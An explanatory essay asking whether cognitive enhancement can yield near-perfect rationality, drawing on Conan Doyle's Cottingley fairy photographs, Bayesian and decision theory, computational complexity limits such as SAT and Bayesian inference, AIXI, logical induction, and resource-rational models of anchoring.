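# Can cognitive enhancement produce near-perfect rationality, or does it only make imperfect reasoning more effective?

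## What do intelligence, rationality, wisdom and cognitive enhancement mean?

Cognitive enhancement is any deliberate increase in a mind's ability to take in, store or process information. Schooling does this, and coffee does too, to a small degree. People hope for larger gains from drugs, genetic selection and artificial intelligence, but they disagree about how much those gains would improve reasoning. Enhancement might bring thinkers close to the ideal that logic, probability and decision theory describe, or it might leave them with the same faults and make them better at defending faulty conclusions.

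Arthur Conan Doyle, the physician who invented Sherlock Holmes, gives some reason to fear that cognitive enhancement would only make imperfect reasoning more effective. In May 1920 he heard of two photographs that appeared to show two girls with fairies and a gnome. The girls, who were cousins, had taken them in 1917 in the Yorkshire village of Cottingley. Doyle took the negatives to Kodak's London offices, where two experts found no sign of trickery, but they thought they could produce such pictures themselves and would not certify them (*The Coming of the Fairies*, 1922). Doyle dismissed this as the old argument that a medium must be conjuring because a conjurer can do the same thing. He told the physicist Oliver Lodge that photographic tricks would be "entirely beyond" two children of the artisan class. When photographers objected that the fairies' shadows did not match the girls', he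 answered that ectoplasm glows faintly. A clairvoyant friend's spirit guide reported that a man with a studio full of cameras had made the picture to please a little girl. Doyle and his collaborator Edward Gardner concluded that the guide had sensed the photographer who examined the negatives for them.

Ferguson (2024), in *Power at play in paranormal history*, explains that the older girl, Elsie Wright, had drawn the fairies, cut them out and mounted them on pins. Ferguson objects to the word "hoax" because the pictures began as a family joke and the girls made more only under pressure from two eminent men. Doyle was also an accomplished amateur photographer who had published thirteen articles in the *British Journal of Photography*, but he left the visit to Cottingley to Gardner, an ardent believer in fairies. According to Losure (2013), in *Sir Arthur and the Fairies*, Gardner saw Elsie's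 watercolours on her parents' walls and still insisted that she could not draw well enough. Doyle, however, did not call the case finally proved, and said he would like to see the result repeated before a disinterested witness.

One such story cannot establish much. In *Nobelists Gone Wild*, Lilienfeld, Basterfield and colleagues (2021) tell Doyle's story alongside those of several Nobel laureates with strange beliefs, and treat the cases as existence proofs that highly intelligent people can be wildly wrong. Nobody knows whether laureates are more prone to such beliefs than other scientists. But Doyle's story does make the question about enhancement concrete. If someone had doubled his memory and speed of thought in 1919, would he have seen through the cut-outs, or would he have found a better explanation of the shadows?

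### Intelligence, rationality and wisdom

Intelligence is the general capacity to learn, reason and solve problems. Psychologists measure it in people by test scores, relying on Charles Spearman's 1904 finding that people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. Researchers measure it in AI systems by performance across tasks. Rationality concerns how a thinker uses that capacity. Epistemic rationality is fitting one's beliefs to the evidence, and instrumental rationality is choosing what best serves one's goals. Practical wisdom is good judgement about which goals are worth pursuing and how to act on them in a particular situation.

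A highly intelligent person can show little epistemic rationality on a particular subject, as Linus Pauling did with vitamin C. Pauling won the 1954 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on the chemical bond. In the 1970s he and a colleague gave large doses of the vitamin to 100 patients with advanced cancer and reported that they lived three to four times as long as 1,000 others at the same hospital, but the two groups did not match in age or stage of disease. Three double-blind trials at the Mayo Clinic then found no benefit. Lilienfeld and colleagues write that Pauling dismissed the trials and went on promoting the vitamin. In Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*, the psychologist Keith Stanovich calls the inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence "dysrationalia".

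Good judgement does not need much schooling, either. Popular Science's *Why the smartest people can make the dumbest mistakes*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist David Robson, opens with a séance that the illusionist Harry Houdini attended with the Doyles in 1922, at which his dead mother supposedly wrote to him. Doyle was enchanted, but Houdini, whose education ended at twelve, noticed that his mother, a Jew, now professed Christianity and wrote in perfect English, a language she had never learned.

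In everyday life, people can be epistemically rational without being instrumentally rational. An investor may correctly conclude from the evidence that a project will never repay another penny, yet defeat her own purpose by putting in more money because she has already spent so much. As for wisdom, imagine a barrister who spends ten years suing his sister over their parents' house, judges the odds soundly at every stage, and wins. If winning was what he wanted most, he was instrumentally rational throughout, but most people would still think him a fool. Aristotle distinguished cleverness about means from practical wisdom.

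### What ideal rationality requires

Ideal rationality sets exact standards for belief and choice. An ideally rational agent never holds beliefs that cannot all be true. It also believes everything that follows logically from its beliefs, however long the proof. Philosophers call this condition logical omniscience. For example, an ideally rational agent that accepts the axioms of arithmetic must also accept every theorem that follows from them.

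Most beliefs are matters of degree, so the ideal extends to probabilities. Each probability must lie between 0 and 1, a certainty must have probability 1, and if two claims cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other holds must equal the sum of their separate probabilities. It follows that the probabilities of rain and of no rain add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes these laws as coherence constraints on degrees of confidence, and mentions the "Dutch book" as one argument for them. Someone who gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 should be willing to pay 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and another 60 pence for one worth £1 if it stays dry. If she buys both, she pays £1.20 for a certain return of £1.

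When new evidence arrives, the agent must revise by Bayes' rule. Write H for a hypothesis, E for the evidence, and P(H | E) for the probability of H given E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H)]

P(H) is the prior, the probability the agent assigned to the hypothesis before seeing this evidence. Stanovich's example in Scientific American is a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The test always detects it, but also gives a positive result for 5 percent of healthy people. When asked how likely it is that a randomly chosen person who tests positive is ill, people most often answer 95 percent. Bayes' rule gives 0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999), or about 2 percent. Among 1,000 people, one ill person and about 50 healthy ones will test positive, so someone who tests positive has roughly a one in 51 chance of being ill.

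The answer depends heavily on the prior. If the woman had come from a group in which one in ten had the disease, the same result would have put her chance of having it at 69 percent. Bayes' rule specifies how much to update a prior, but not which prior to start with or whether the other inputs are accurate. Doyle's reasoning was consistent with the rule. He believed the girls could not have faked the photographs, so he thought such photographs were very improbable if there were no fairies, and therefore counted strongly for fairies. His mistake was in judging the photographs so improbable without fairies. Ferguson shows that by 1905 a manufacturer was advertising a camera to amateurs as specially suited to trick photographs.

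The standard for rational choice is expected utility. An agent scores each possible outcome of an option by how much they value it, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability, adds up the products, and picks the option with the highest total. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 is better than a gamble with the same prizes and a two-thirds chance of losing. If utility is money, the totals are €5 and €0.

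John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that this rule follows from conditions on preference alone. The agent must be able to rank any two gambles, and the rankings must never run in a circle. If one gamble ranks between two others, the agent must be indifferent between it and some mixture of those two. Mixing the same third gamble, in the same proportion, into each of two options must never reverse their order. Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if maximizing an expected utility. Not everyone accepts all of them as requirements of reason; the encyclopedia entry treats the requirement to rank every pair as more a mathematical convenience than a principle of rationality. More important here, the conditions put no limit on what the agent may want, so the barrister can satisfy all of them.

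### Too little thinking, and thinking aimed at the wrong target

The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out in 1967 that the ideal fails for any agent whose thinking uses resources. According to the theory, someone who must bet on a remote digit of pi should calculate the digit, since it follows from what she already knows, even if the calculation would cost more than the prize.

The economist Herbert Simon had by then been developing an alternative for some time. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) proposed replacing the all-knowing "economic man" with an agent whose rationality fits the information and computing capacity that organisms really have, an idea known as bounded rationality. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) wrote that rationality is bounded mainly because people do not know all their alternatives, are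 uncertain about outside events, and cannot calculate all the consequences. So they search until they find something good enough, which he called satisficing. For example, a woman selling her house decides what price would satisfy her and takes the first offer that reaches it. If the offers are poor, she lowers the price she will accept.

Simon came to the idea through a quarrel in Milwaukee in the 1930s. Two officials agreed on the aims of the city's recreation programme but fought continually over whether to spend money on maintaining playgrounds or on supervising play. Neither could calculate what another dollar would achieve in either use, so each relied on his own department's picture of a playground. One saw it as a green oasis in a grey city, and the other saw it as a place where children play with adult guidance. Simon added that when the facts don't settle such a question, self-interest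 and the drive for power can also shape the picture.

That last remark points to a different fault. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people search for, weigh or interpret evidence so as to reach a conclusion they favour. They need not be lying or lazy, and why they do it is disputed. Robson argues in Popular Science that Doyle was thinking too much, using his analytical powers to explain away contrary evidence. The details support this. Doyle consulted several experts and admits that he "leaned heavily" on the one who endorsed the pictures without reserve.

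Scientific American describes a puzzle from the computer scientist Hector Levesque. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? More than 80 percent of people say there is no way to tell, but the answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she is not, married Jack is looking at her. Most people can work through both cases once they are told to. Those who got it wrong had stopped reasoning too soon, and they had no stake in Anne's marital status that could have biased them.

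Some errors come from too little computation, and others from computation aimed at a welcome conclusion instead of a true one. More thinking should correct the puzzle-solver's error, but it may only give Doyle more arguments for the conclusion he wants. Real mistakes often mix the two, and some fit neither description well. A person who has never learned to use base rates will answer 95 percent to the disease problem even if they sincerely want the right answer, and thinking ten times faster would only get them to 95 percent sooner. Stanovich calls this a gap in "mindware", the rules and procedures that a person has to learn before using them.

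### What counts as enhancement

In *Cognitive Enhancement*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2009) define the term as the "amplification or extension of core capacities of the mind" by improving information processing inside or outside the head. The core capacities are perception, attention, understanding, memory, and the use of information to guide behaviour. They exclude teaching a narrow skill and curing a specific disorder, although they concede that the line between therapy and enhancement is hard to draw. The definition does not require truer beliefs or better choices, so it includes a change that doubles how much someone remembers even if they remember only what flatters them.

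Some methods change the person, and education is the oldest of these. Memory training can be very effective for lists of numbers but seems to help little with complex everyday activities. Bostrom and Sandberg also discuss drugs such as modafinil, a narcolepsy treatment that improved working memory in healthy volunteers, perhaps by making them consider a problem more thoroughly before responding. They doubted that magnetic stimulation of the brain would ever be practical. They also expected little from inserting a few favourable genes, because each known variant accounted for less than one percent of the differences in intelligence between people. Selecting among embryos is another genetic method. This evidence is as of 2009.

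Other methods give the person a tool, such as pen and paper, a calculator, a search engine or, more recently, an AI assistant that can find facts and draft arguments. Bostrom and Sandberg already thought computing had produced the most dramatic gains.

Artificial reasoners, which do their own thinking, can be included under cognitive enhancement, although strictly, building one amplifies nobody's mind. Bostrom and Sandberg include embryo selection, which also creates a more capable individual without improving anyone who already exists. Artificial reasoners raise the same question about reasoning, which is whether later systems come closer to the ideal if engineers make each one more powerful than the last.

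### Two views and what they predict

One view, which may be called the convergence view, is that cognitive enhancement can produce near-perfect rationality. It starts from the limits Simon listed: ignorance of alternatives, uncertainty about events and inability to calculate. These are all shortages of knowledge or calculating ability, which enhancement relieves. A mind that draws more consequences from its beliefs will also find its own contradictions more often, and so have more chances to fix them. Some practical evidence supports this view. Simon observed that the advice of decision theory changes as computers grow more powerful, and that business practice follows. He thought firms had cut their inventories significantly once they began to calculate when to reorder. If the convergence view is right, errors should shrink as ability rises, on charged subjects as well as neutral ones, and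 confidence should match accuracy more closely. Two strong reasoners who share their evidence should usually end up closer to agreement than two weak ones would.

According to the persistence view, enhancement leaves a reasoner's characteristic faults in place and makes it more skilled at acting on them. Defenders of this view can agree that a stronger reasoner solves more puzzles, but they deny that this skill transfers to questions on which the reasoner already favours an answer. Robson takes roughly this view of people's most tightly held beliefs. Bostrom and Sandberg, who are sympathetic to enhancement, warn that education can produce fanatics and "skilled rationalizers" as well as better thinkers. If the persistence view is right, greater ability will improve performance where nothing is at stake, but will help little, or even do harm, where something is. The ablest people on opposite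 sides of a charged question should disagree more than the rest, and an artificial reasoner with a built-in bias should act on it more competently as it improves.

An intermediate view is that the answer depends on the kind of error. Random slips and mistakes from stopping too soon should become rarer with more cognitive power, but errors that consistently point the same way, because of a bad prior or a favoured conclusion, need not. Doyle's case can be divided in this way. Losure notes that the girls modelled their fairies on illustrations in a 1915 children's gift book, and a better memory or a modern image search might have brought those illustrations to his attention. It is harder to guess what he would have concluded from them. He had noticed that the pipes in the photographs were the kind the ancients gave to fauns, and he took the resemblance as evidence that the fairies were real.

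## Could any finite reasoner be perfectly rational?

No finite reasoner could fully meet the standards of ideal rationality. Some obstacles come from limited speed, and a faster machine can reduce them slightly, but others would remain even for a machine with unlimited time. How much these obstacles matter for enhancement depends on how often a reasoner encounters them in practice.

### Checking beliefs for contradictions

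Suppose a woman believes four things about a party: Ann or Ben came; if Ben came, so did Cal; Cal stayed away; and Ann stayed away. Any three of these beliefs are consistent, but all four together are not, so she would miss the contradiction if she compared only two or three at a time. She would be certain to find it by writing a truth table, with a line for every combination of who came and who didn't, and checking whether all four beliefs are true on any line. The table has eight lines for three guests, and each additional guest doubles the number.

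In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak worked out how soon this method fails. He imagined a computer that checks one line in the time light takes to cross a proton and runs for 20 billion years, which was then the estimated age of the universe. It could not have finished checking beliefs built from only 138 logically independent claims.

His arithmetic is correct. If a proton is 10⁻¹⁵ metres across, light crosses it in about 3.3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. Twenty billion years is about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds, so a machine that checks one line in each crossing time would check 1.9 × 10⁴¹ lines. It could finish a table for 137 claims, which has 1.7 × 10⁴¹ lines, but not one for 138, which has 3.5 × 10⁴¹. With a modern value for the proton's width and a universe 13.8 billion years old, the smallest number of claims whose table the machine could not finish drops from 138 to 136.

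Since 2³⁰ is about a billion, a machine a billion times faster could handle only 30 more claims, or 168 in total. Anyone's beliefs involve far more than that.

There are faster methods than a truth table, though. Computer scientists have studied the case, called 3-SAT, in which every belief has the form "at least one of these three things is so". In *3-SAT Faster and Simpler*, Timon Hertli (2011) proved that a method using random choices needs about 1.307ⁿ steps for n claims, leaving aside smaller factors. For 138 claims that is roughly 10¹⁶ steps, which a modern supercomputer could manage. With this method, Cherniak's machine could check about 350 claims, and making it a billion times faster would add 77. Cherniak's number therefore depends on his choice of method, but the work still multiplies with each new claim.

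### P versus NP

Whether some method avoids this explosion altogether is a case of the P versus NP problem. P contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check that quickly. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone with the data could check a proposed group, but nobody knows a way to find one much faster than trying every group.

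Cook (1971) showed in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* that a fast way of telling whether a formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true on every line of its truth table, would yield a fast way of solving every problem in NP. Both logical demands of ideal rationality require this test. A claim follows from a set of beliefs when "if all of these beliefs are true, so is the claim" is a tautology, and the beliefs contradict one another when "at least one of these beliefs is false" is a tautology.

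As of early December 2026, P versus NP remains open. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* that most computer scientists expect P and NP to differ, which would mean that no method can check every set of beliefs quickly. They also report that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson now feels a proof is not far off. Fortnow does not expect to see one in his lifetime.

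AI systems have settled two related questions this autumn. The first was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs a number of steps that grows exponentially in the worst case, as Hertli's bound does. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic published its own the next day in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), where o(n) is a quantity that grows more slowly than n. On 23 November both companies released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the refutation lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent and that the November proofs raised it to 96.

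The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis would barely help Cherniak's machine. Szeider (2026) calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm still searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store so large a problem. Even a proof that P equals NP might not help because the resulting algorithm could be too slow to use, as Fortnow notes.

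Logical omniscience, or believing everything that one's beliefs imply, would be out of reach even if P equals NP. *Belief and Incompleteness*, a paper on how to model belief, opens with two chess computers that know the rules. Since the rules settle whether White can force a win, the computers conclude that they must know the answer, and see no reason to play. An unimaginably large computer could work through chess because the game is finite, but arithmetic is infinite. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement, whether it follows from the axioms. A machine could print theorems one after another and would eventually reach each of them, but at any moment infinitely many would remain. If a statement had not yet appeared, no general method could tell whether it ever would.

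### Working out probabilities

An agent that assigns probabilities has more to keep track of. With 138 yes-or-no claims, it would need a probability for each of 3.5 × 10⁴¹ combinations. Bayesian networks, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, avoid this by recording only how each claim depends on the few that directly influence it. If no claim has more than three direct influences, 138 × 8 = 1,104 numbers are enough.

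Getting answers out of the network is harder. Gregory Cooper (1990), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Inference Using Bayesian Belief Networks*, proved that it is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. His proof builds a consistency check into a network. In the party example, each guest has an even chance of coming, each belief has its own node, and a final node is true only if all the beliefs are. With the first three beliefs, the final node has a probability of one in eight, because they are all true only if Ann came alone. With the fourth belief added, the probability is zero. Computing that probability is therefore enough to tell whether the beliefs are consistent.

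When there is no evidence to take into account, we can get a good approximate answer by simulating the network many times with random numbers and counting the results. But to estimate the probability of a disease given an unusual set of symptoms, we must discard every run in which those symptoms don't appear, and if the symptoms are rare enough, no runs will be left.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby (1993) proved in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks Is NP-hard* that even approximating probabilities is hard in the worst case. An agent can keep its error within 50 percentage points by answering "50 percent" to every question, but guaranteeing a smaller error for every network and every piece of evidence is NP-hard.

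This matters for psychology because many cognitive scientists model the mind as carrying out Bayesian inference. When critics object that no brain could do the calculations, these scientists often reply that the brain approximates them. Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij (2011) answer in *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* that the approximation is generally intractable too. A modeller has to say which situations the mind can handle quickly and what makes them easier. Exact inference may turn out to be fast in those situations as well, and then approximation isn't needed to explain the mind's speed. It is also unclear what would count as a good approximation, since a diagnosis nearly as probable as the best one may name entirely different diseases.

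The same trouble affects choice, since finding the option with the highest expected utility is an optimisation problem. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*, the result implies that many optimisation problems are NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than a standard technique already does.

### An ideal agent with unlimited computing power

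In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an agent for which none of this would be an obstacle. He described it at length in *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). AIXI acts, receives an observation and a reward, and acts again, aiming for the highest total reward. It assumes that some computer program generates everything it observes, but does not know which one.

AIXI applies Bayes' rule and expected utility to every hypothesis that a computer program could express. It starts by giving every possible program a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the program's length in bits, so a program gets about a thousandth of the weight of one ten bits shorter. Ray Solomonoff proposed this prior in the 1960s to make precise the idea that simpler explanations deserve more credence. After each observation, AIXI eliminates every program that would have produced a different observation. It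 then scores each plan it could follow by adding up the rewards that the remaining programs would deliver, multiplied by their weights, and takes the first step of the plan with the highest total.

No computer can run AIXI. It eliminates programs based on their output, but some run for ever without producing any, and Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can identify all of them. Hutter also described a reduced version that runs only programs up to a certain length, each for a fixed number of steps. A computer could run that in principle, but each extra bit of length doubles the work. Cherniak's machine would run out of time before making its first decision if the limit were 138 bits, about 17 typed characters.

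Even with unlimited computing power, AIXI's decisions would depend on its prior. A hypothesis that is short in one programming language may be long in another. This matters less for prediction as evidence accumulates, because translating between two languages adds only a fixed number of bits, but it can affect actions permanently. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed priors that favour a world in which any departure from a particular routine ends all reward permanently. An AIXI agent with such a prior sticks to the routine, however poor, as long as it expects at least a little reward from it. Because the agent never tries anything else, it never gets the evidence that would correct its belief.

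This is the clearest theoretical support for the persistence view. The agent calculates without error and has all the computing power it could use, but it still behaves foolishly because of its prior. Leike and Hutter chose that prior to cause trouble, so the result does not show that real reasoners have such priors. An agent that sometimes experimented at random might also discover that the routine was unnecessary.

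### Getting better for ever

The usual laws of probability don't allow uncertainty about mathematics. Someone betting on a remote digit of pi, as in Savage's example, might sensibly give each digit a probability of 10 percent, but that would break the laws. *Logical Induction* (Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable reasoner that can hold such probabilities and improve them.

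Their reasoner works like a market. For every mathematical statement, a share pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for the statement. Each day a theorem-prover announces more theorems. The traders are computer programs, and eventually they include every trading strategy that runs in polynomial time. One trader might look for pairs of contradictory statements whose prices add up to more than $1, and sell both. Another might notice that statements of a certain form keep turning out to be true, and buy them while they are cheap.

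The algorithm gives each trader a limited budget and combines all their strategies into one. It then looks for prices at which the combined trader can make at most a tiny profit, whichever way the open questions turn out. Such prices always exist because the traders must adjust their orders smoothly as prices change. As a result, no trader that risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

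Garrabrant and colleagues derive many other properties from that one. The price of every statement eventually settles, and the final prices obey the laws of probability. If a fast program can write out an endless series of theorems, their prices approach $1 in step with the series, even if the proofs take much longer to find. If no fast trader can find a pattern in certain digits of pi, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. The reasoner also comes to trust its own future prices, within limits.

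These guarantees apply only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if someone replaces its prices with arbitrary ones on any finite number of days, such as the first trillion, because the traders' extra winnings would be finite. No one could calculate, for each price, a date by which it will be close to its final value, because a computer could then use those dates to work out a fully coherent set of probabilities for arithmetic, which is impossible. Logical induction therefore supports the convergence view with a proof that a computable reasoner can improve towards coherence without limit, but it gives no reason to expect much progress by any particular date.

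### How often do the limits matter?

NP-hardness describes the worst cases, which may be rare. David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque tested this in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* (1992). They generated random 3-SAT problems and measured how much work a standard procedure needed to solve them. The procedure soon found solutions to problems with few constraints and contradictions in problems with many. The hard problems clustered around 4.3 constraints per variable, where about half of the problems had a solution. Engineers who check chip designs now routinely use programs to solve problems with hundreds of thousands of variables. Fortnow accepts that such programs could work perfectly well on the problems people care about even if P ≠ NP.

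This reply works well for someone reasoning about the ordinary world, but less well when other people choose the problems. Much of modern encryption depends on problems that anyone can create in a fraction of a second and that, as far as the public knows, nobody can solve in a reasonable time.

Real problems also have structure that a reasoner can use. If a Bayesian network branches like a tree, with no loops, exact inference takes time roughly proportional to the network's size, and nearly tree-like networks are manageable too. Kwisthout, Hans Bodlaender and Linda van der Gaag argued in 2010 that no general method could be fast without such structure, but they assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so their argument no longer stands. Cooper's result does not rely on that assumption. Dagum and Luby themselves showed in 1997 that fast approximation is possible when none of the network's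 conditional probabilities is too close to zero.

Some important problems have little of this structure. Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan (1999), in *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*, studied a medical network that links about 600 diseases to 4,000 findings. A single symptom can have many possible causes, and evidence for one lowers the probability of the rest. In difficult cases, the standard exact method would have had to consider about 150 nodes jointly, more than Cherniak's machine could handle, so Jaakkola and Jordan used an approximation instead. Contested beliefs may depend on one another in a similar way. Doyle's judgement of the Cottingley photographs depended on his views about mediums, ectoplasm, trick photography and the abilities of working-class children.

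Finally, a reasoner can be excellent without being perfect. Chess computers beat every human player without knowing whether White can force a win. In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) complained that philosophers of psychology had accepted highly idealised conceptions of rationality rather uncritically. On Cherniak's account, a creature needs to make only some of the appropriate inferences to count as having beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes epistemologists who go further and hold that complete consistency is the wrong standard for humans, because no human could check for it.

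One can also keep the standard and ask how far someone falls short of it. The woman who gave both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 was willing to lose 20 pence for certain. Had she given each 0.51, she would have lost 2 pence. *Why Be (Approximately) Coherent?* (Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel, 2018) argues that an agent who reduces her incoherence in the right way also brings her probabilities closer to the truth, whatever the truth turns out to be. So coming closer to the ideal can be worthwhile even if nobody reaches it.

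But if P and NP differ, Dagum and Luby's theorem shows that no fast reasoner can guarantee even a roughly correct answer to every question about what its own beliefs imply. Near-perfect rationality would then have to mean doing very well on the problems a reasoner actually meets, which depends partly on how it divides its limited computation among them.

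## How much of the gap can more speed, memory and time close?

More speed, memory and time can close most of the gap when a reasoner falls short of the ideal because it stops thinking too soon. On their own, they don't correct a false assumption. If two faults have been cancelling each other out, removing only one makes the reasoner's conclusions worse.

### Making the best use of limited computation

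Even if nobody can meet the ideal, we can ask whether a thinker makes the best use of the computing power it has. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, call this resource rationality and use it to explain human judgement. A shopper who picks a familiar jam in ten seconds is resource-rational if a slightly better one would not be worth the twenty minutes needed to compare them all.

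The computer science paper *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) points out that a perfectly rational agent would have to take the best action at every instant, but working out that action takes time. A chess program that works through every line of play will eventually find the right move, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. The program could first calculate how long to spend on each move, but that calculation also takes time and is often harder than choosing the move.

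Russell and Subramanian therefore judge the whole program instead of each move. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program the same machine could run would do better in the same environment. Its designer can decide in advance how far ahead it should look, so the machine does not have to work that out during the game.

Lieder and Griffiths note that this standard is always attainable, because every machine has some best program. A reasoner can therefore meet it and still be far from the ideal. A pocket chess computer could be running the best program it has room for and still lose to a decent club player. The best design may also include snap judgements. Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021), in *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories*, found a plausible range of conditions in which a mind does best with two systems, one that answers without deliberating and a slower, more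 accurate one that deliberates.

People fall short of the ideal partly because they have little computing power and partly because they use it badly. Lieder's doctoral thesis, *Beyond bounded rationality*, compares people's choices among gambles with the best strategies for a mind with the same limits. On average, people were at most 88 percent as resource-rational as they could have been. Better thinking habits could close that gap, but people would need more computing power to do better than those strategies allow.

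### Anchoring and when to stop thinking

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number it landed on, then asked them to estimate the percentage. People gave higher estimates when the wheel had landed on a high number. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from the number they are given, the anchor, and adjust too little. In 1995 Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman gave some people high anchors and others low ones for 15 quantities. On average, the two groups' estimates were about half as far apart as the anchors.

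Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) argue in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* that this apparent mistake may come from using a limited mind well. In their model, a person starts at the anchor and repeatedly considers a small random change to her estimate. If the new value seems more likely, given what she knows, she adopts it. If it seems less likely, she sometimes adopts it anyway, but the less likely it seems, the more often she rejects it. Statisticians use the same procedure, called Markov chain Monte Carlo, for probability calculations too large to do exactly. After enough steps, the anchor no longer affects her estimate. But the early steps remove most of the error, so she may do best to stop while her estimate still leans towards the anchor.

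A simplified version shows how much a faster mind would gain. Let the anchor be b units away from the right answer, let each step leave a fraction r of the remaining error, and let each step cost c, in the same units as the error. After t steps, the error plus the cost of thinking comes to

b × rᵗ + c × t

The first term shrinks as thinking continues and the second grows. Setting the rate of change to zero gives the best place to stop, and the error that remains there is

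c ÷ (−ln r)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take b = 10 and r = 0.9, so that each step removes a tenth of the error. If a step costs 0.5, the person should stop after about 7 steps, with an error of 4.7. A mind ten times faster, which pays only 0.05 for the same step, should take about 29 steps and end with an error of 0.47. It also finishes sooner, because 29 of its steps take less time than three of the slower mind's. These numbers are only illustrative, but as long as thinking is worthwhile at all, making each step ten times cheaper cuts the remaining error tenfold.

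A better starting point can save effort without improving accuracy. The formula does not contain b, so someone whose memory supplies an anchor only 5 units off will stop almost at once, still with an error of about 4.7. A better method does improve accuracy. If each step removed a fifth of the error instead of a tenth, she would stop with an error of 2.2, even at the original cost of 0.5 per step.

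In this model, anchoring errors come from stopping early, so more speed removes them, even though they always point towards the anchor rather than varying at random.

Some experiments fit the model. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich asked questions for which people supply their own anchor. When asked for the boiling point of water on Mount Everest, for example, many people start from 100°C and adjust downwards. On average, people who had to remember eight letters while answering adjusted 72 percent of the way to the right answer, while people with nothing else to remember adjusted 101 percent. Two later experiments separately varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors. People adjusted less when the penalty for time was higher and more when the penalty for errors was higher.

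However, offering money for accuracy usually made no difference when the experimenter had supplied the anchor. Some psychologists concluded that these anchors work differently, by bringing to mind facts that agree with them. If so, more thinking may not help. Defenders of the model reply that people know less about the quantities in those experiments. If almost any value seems plausible to someone, a step in the wrong direction is nearly as likely as a step in the right one, so extra steps help little.

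### Errors that more thinking leaves alone

In the model, the steps lead to the value that the reasoner's own knowledge supports, which may be wrong. In an online survey of 60 people, the half who said they knew less about the United Nations typically thought it had about 46 member countries, but it has 193. The model predicts that if one of them thought about the question for a year without consulting anything, she would settle on about 46.

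The table repeats the earlier example with an added fixed error of 3 caused by a false assumption. The best stopping point stays the same because no amount of thinking reduces the new error.

| Cost of each step | Best number of steps | Error from stopping early | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 4.7 | 7.7 |
| 0.05 | 29 | 0.47 | 3.5 |
| 0.005 | 51 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The first tenfold speed-up cuts the total error by more than half, but the second cuts the remaining error by only about an eighth. The false assumption accounts for 39 percent of the slowest reasoner's error and 98 percent of the fastest reasoner's.

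The two errors can push an estimate in opposite directions. If the experimenter had offered 200 as an anchor, a poorly informed person would have started close to the truth by luck, and each step towards 46 would have taken her further from it. She could correct her mistake in seconds by looking the number up, but that would take new evidence rather than faster thinking. How much enhancement reduces this kind of error therefore depends on whether a stronger reasoner spends its extra time checking its assumptions.

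### Faster reasoners and harder problems

A faster reasoner can also attempt problems that were not worth her time before. Suppose the initial error is 10 and each step removes only 1 percent of the remaining error, so the first step gains 0.1. A reasoner whose time is worth 0.5 per step should just go with her first guess. With a tenfold speed-up, each step takes only 0.05 worth of time, so she should take about 70 steps. She will stop with an error of 5.0, slightly more than the slower reasoner had on the easier problem. Comparing the two reasoners only on the problems they chose to think about would therefore show no benefit from the speed-up, although the faster reasoner does much better on both problems.

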